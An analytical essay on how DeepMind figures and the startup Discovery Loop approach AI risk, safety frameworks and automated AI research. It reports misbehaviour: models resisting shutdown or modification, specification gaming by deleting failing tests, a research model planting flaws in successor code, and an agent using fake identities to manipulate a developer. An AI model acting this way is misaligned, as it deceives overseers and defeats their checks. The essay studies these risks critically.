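Shane Legg stated his views earliest. In a written interview in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

In April 2025, Legg, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan were among some thirty authors of a long paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It sorts the dangers into four kinds:

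- Misuse: a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example to attack a power grid.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly does something its developers didn't want.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, companies and AI systems interact, and no single one of them could have prevented it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) thought the matter was fairly urgent, writing in the post that introduced the paper, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, that AGI "could be here within the coming years".

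Most of what Vinyals has said about harm fits on this list, though he left out misalignment. His "dual use" is misuse, and the wrong answers he discussed with Ara are mistakes. The suicides that Ara asked him about would also fit better under mistakes than misuse. Researchers losing their jobs to AI could count as a structural risk.

Dragan and Vinyals have both talked about models that get things wrong. Their ideas are compatible, but Vinyals leaves the task of dealing with errors mostly to the public, while Dragan gives it to developers. Vinyals told Ara that users need other sources of knowledge to catch errors. When Google announced Dragan's new safety organisation in February 2024, she told TechCrunch that she wanted models "to know what they don't know". Such a model would warn a user who had no way to check the answer.

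Helen King's published concerns are close to Dragan's. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) discussed misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" what the models were doing. It also warned that models might speed up AI research "to potentially destabilizing levels". Vinyals made this second subject the theme of his speech in Barcelona two months later.

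### What testing can show

When Vinyals called evaluation "incredibly hard" on the Google podcast, he meant measuring capability. The safety leaders face a further difficulty, which they call the evidence dilemma in their 2025 paper. Developers have to prepare safeguards before there is clear evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, because by then it may be too late to start.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" proposes two lines of defence against misalignment, rather than relying on a model passing its tests. Developers first train the model to behave as intended, using other AI systems to help people judge work too complicated for them to check alone. They then monitor the model and limit what it can access, in case the training has failed.

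Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon follows this pattern. It has a separate chapter on loss of control, which describes monitoring meant to catch and prevent harmful actions by the model and includes a section on the key assumptions behind the assessment. Testers also looked for specification gaming, in which a model follows an instruction literally but defeats its purpose. For example, a coding model told to make all the tests pass might delete the ones that fail.

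Google DeepMind says in its Frontier Safety Framework that the science is still developing and that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Vinyals's remark to Ara that Google tests tools before releasing them is consistent with this, but he didn't say what remains uncertain after a good test result, which the safety leaders regard as a large part of the problem.

### Whether competition should slow down

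Vinyals and the safety leaders are closer on this question, because neither has said much about it in the works discussed here. The 2025 paper covers technical methods and largely sets aside structural risks, which would include a race between companies. King's promise in July 2026 not to launch a model without the right safeguards concerns one company's releases and does not address whether the industry as a whole should move more slowly.

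Demis Hassabis has been more direct. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said that a somewhat slower pace than he expected would be better for society, but that this would require international coordination. He also said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. The position sounds sincere, but its condition is very demanding, and his own lab was racing in the meantime. By August 2026 he was describing humanity as "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. The singularity is the point at which machines begin to speed up their own development.

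Competition also affects the framework's rules. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant company adopts them. When it decides whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release, it may consider what rival models can already do. If a competitor has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google's release adds less risk than it otherwise would. This is reasonable for any single launch, but if every company reasons the same way, the least careful one ends up setting the standard for the others.

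### The person or the job?

Vinyals may emphasize technology simply because he is a technical leader. Koray Kavukcuoglu is a useful comparison because he also built models and was senior to Vinyals at the lab. He has compared safe AI to aircraft, which engineers design to be safe from the start. In September 2022, he and Lila Ibrahim helped write a DeepMind post on how the lab had decided to release AlphaFold's predictions. The lab had consulted more than 30 outside experts, including specialists in biosecurity and human rights.

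Kavukcuoglu, also a technical leader at DeepMind, spoke about responsible release in some detail, which suggests that the difference in emphasis isn't entirely due to the job. This is only weak evidence about Vinyals as a person, because Kavukcuoglu had a broader post that involved more speaking for the lab.

The aircraft comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds. Good design is only part of why flying is safe. Regulators outside the manufacturer must certify a new aircraft before it carries passengers, and independent investigators publish what they learn from crashes. Engineers also understand why wings fail much better than anyone understands why a language model misbehaves. Kavukcuoglu's point supports building safety into training, as Dragan's teams do, but it would also support much stronger outside checks than Gemini has had.

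### Why Google treats automated AI research as a risk

Vinyals and DeepMind's safety leaders have both thought about AI systems that do AI research. In Barcelona, Vinyals asked what would happen to the researchers, while the safety leaders have asked what would happen to everyone else.

In their 2025 paper, DeepMind's safety leaders consider it plausible that automated research would produce more and better AI systems, which would then automate still more research, in a "runaway positive feedback loop". People would have very little time to notice a new problem and react. They expect that AI may have to take over more of the safety work too, to keep it from falling behind, and they don't conclude that automation should stop.

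In the framework, Google DeepMind is concerned about more than a runaway loop. It warns that this ability, if badly managed, could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". For example, someone who stole such a model could use it to build more dangerous ones. A misaligned model working as a researcher could plant a flaw in the code that trains its successor. Even without theft or misalignment, laws and defences designed for one generation of AI might be out of date before they took effect.

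The framework has two critical capability levels for this. A model reaches the first, acceleration, when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. It reaches the second, automation, when it can fully do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same total cost. Google recommends tighter protection of the model's weights at each level, which may include preventing any employee from accessing the weights alone at the first and isolating the weights at the second. Google says the whole industry would have to adopt the security recommended for the second level.

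The framework gives no figure for "substantially", so Google has a lot of room to decide whether a model has crossed the first threshold. A model crosses it only once progress has already sped up, and Google's early warning alerts are supposed to make up for this by going off sooner. Along with its tests, the company can use evidence of how much its own research has sped up. For other dangers, it has to allow for outsiders who work much harder than its testers to draw out an ability, but it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does.

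Since September 2025, Google has also applied its safety-case reviews to large-scale use of such models inside the company. This change is important because a model that does AI research could cause trouble while only Google's staff are using it, whereas a model that helps criminals does its damage after release. However, the rule does not require Google to show that its safeguards against misbehaviour are adequate before it develops the model further, only before a release or a high-risk internal use.

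### How Gemini 4 Argon measured up

Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" from Argon, but also that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

These findings can both be true because speeding up one part of a project doesn't shorten the others. Suppose programming takes up 40 per cent of a research project's time and AI makes the programming ten times faster. The programming now takes 4 per cent of the original time and the rest still takes 60 per cent, so the whole project takes 64 per cent as long as before, making it about 1.6 times faster. To make the project much faster still, the company would have to speed up the rest, such as training runs and decisions about what to try next.

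Progress at Anthropic shows why the missing figure matters. DeepTech深科技's *Jeff Dean对话李飞飞* (2026) summarises a study of Anthropic's internal research that the evaluation organisation METR published on 5 November 2026. METR found that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on a set of clearly measurable tasks (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that using AI in research was probably an important reason, but it also found that AI could not yet do significant research on its own at the key stages of training a model.

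Nobody outside Google can tell from the threshold's wording whether a similar speed-up, if Google measured one in its own work, would count as "substantial". Almost twice as fast sounds substantial, but Google could reply that scores on measurable tasks overstate general progress.

### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop, the company Vinyals co-founded, is trying to automate the same work. On its launch page in August 2026, the company said it would start with machine-learning research and move on to other sciences later. It planned to run thousands of experiments in parallel and to be its own first customer, using what it built to "rapidly optimize our own technology stack".

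Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* on 2 December that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 staff. Its agents had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on its models, its infrastructure and other problems. Dean wrote that the company was "starting to close the loop" and had shown early results to a few other companies. Alphabet is among the investors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* that the valuation is undisclosed.

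Neither the launch page nor the December post sets out a safety policy. The December page's menu and footer link to a privacy policy and terms of use, but not to any rules on dangerous capabilities or on supervising the agents. The company may have unpublished internal rules, and it probably has no legal duty to publish any. California's law on frontier models, as passed in 2025, requires a public safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

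Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profit. According to Dean, the company exists so that people can benefit from scientific and technical advances much sooner. Public benefit status would help the directors defend a decision to slow down for safety, but it doesn't require them to test for anything, and they could equally cite the company's purpose as a reason to hurry.

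#### The founders' case

The founders argue that science is slow because people have to run many experiments one after another. On its launch page, Discovery Loop lists better medicines, cheaper solar power and clean water among its eventual goals. If its methods work, delay will also do harm, because people will die of diseases that faster research would have cured.

At a Stanford conference in autumn 2026, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li asked Dean whether Silicon Valley was exaggerating recursive self-improvement. According to DeepTech深科技, Dean distinguished two cases. An AI system that tests many designs for a program that reads medical scans will improve that program, but the system gets no better at research. The improvement becomes recursive only if the system also gets better at finding improvements. Even then, he said, the process can't speed up without limit, because computers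 must still run the experiments and store and analyse the data.

He is right about the limit, but the safety leaders' worry doesn't depend on infinite speed, only on research moving faster than people can check it. Dean's own example shows how this could happen. An experiment ends at two in the morning and the researcher comes back at eight, whereas an automated system would start the next one at once. That would save six hours, but by morning the agents could be several experiments further on, and nobody would have looked at the first result.

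#### The case for concern

Agents that write code and run experiments need access to computers, and some agents have already abused that access. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that an Anthropic agent had created fake identities during a test and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code, Axios reported. The test was unusually permissive and there was no known harm. But automated research routinely involves getting a person to approve code changes, so the incident is relevant to any company that relies on such research.

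*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided on the risks, timing and possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last did. Many still considered automated AI research the field's most urgent risk.

Some people seem to take both the promise and the danger seriously. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, invested in Discovery Loop. He also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) with senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, so his investment doesn't show that he thinks the work is harmless.

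Discovery Loop's small size is a partial defence. A company with 43 staff and no public product has less to put in a safety policy than Google, and its models may be far below Google's thresholds. Dean also says in his post that the company has complete control over how its agents write code and where experiments run, which could make the agents easier to supervise. However, he claims that it runs experiments on the scale of much larger organisations and is at least ten times as productive per person as anything the team has seen elsewhere. If so, the number of staff is a poor guide to how much there is to supervise.

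The December post and the Stanford answers are Dean's, so they are not evidence of what Vinyals thinks. The launch page represents the views of all four founders, so it is only weak evidence of his own. At Google, safety leaders and councils wrote the rules he worked under. As one of four founders, he is now much better placed to ask for rules himself. The company could start by publishing which dangerous abilities it tests for, which changes need a person's approval and who can stop a loop.
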